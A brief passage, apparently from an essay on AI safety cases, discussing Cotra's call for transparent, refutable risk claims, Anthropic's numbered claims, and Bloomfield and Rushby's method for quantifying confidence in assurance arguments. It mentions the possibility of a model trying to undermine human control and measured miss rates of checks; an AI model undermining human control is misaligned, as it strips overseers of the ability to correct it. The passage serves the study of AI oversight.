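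Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is premature to talk of verifying safety cases, because companies don't yet make structured, standardized claims that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Anthropic's numbered claims are a step toward the structure she wants, but an outsider can't easily refute a claim that something is "somewhat unlikely". Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, offer a method for calculating how much confidence an argument provides, based on how it divides up its claims. A developer using such a method would have to replace words like "moderate" with numbers, which critics could then compare with measured miss rates.
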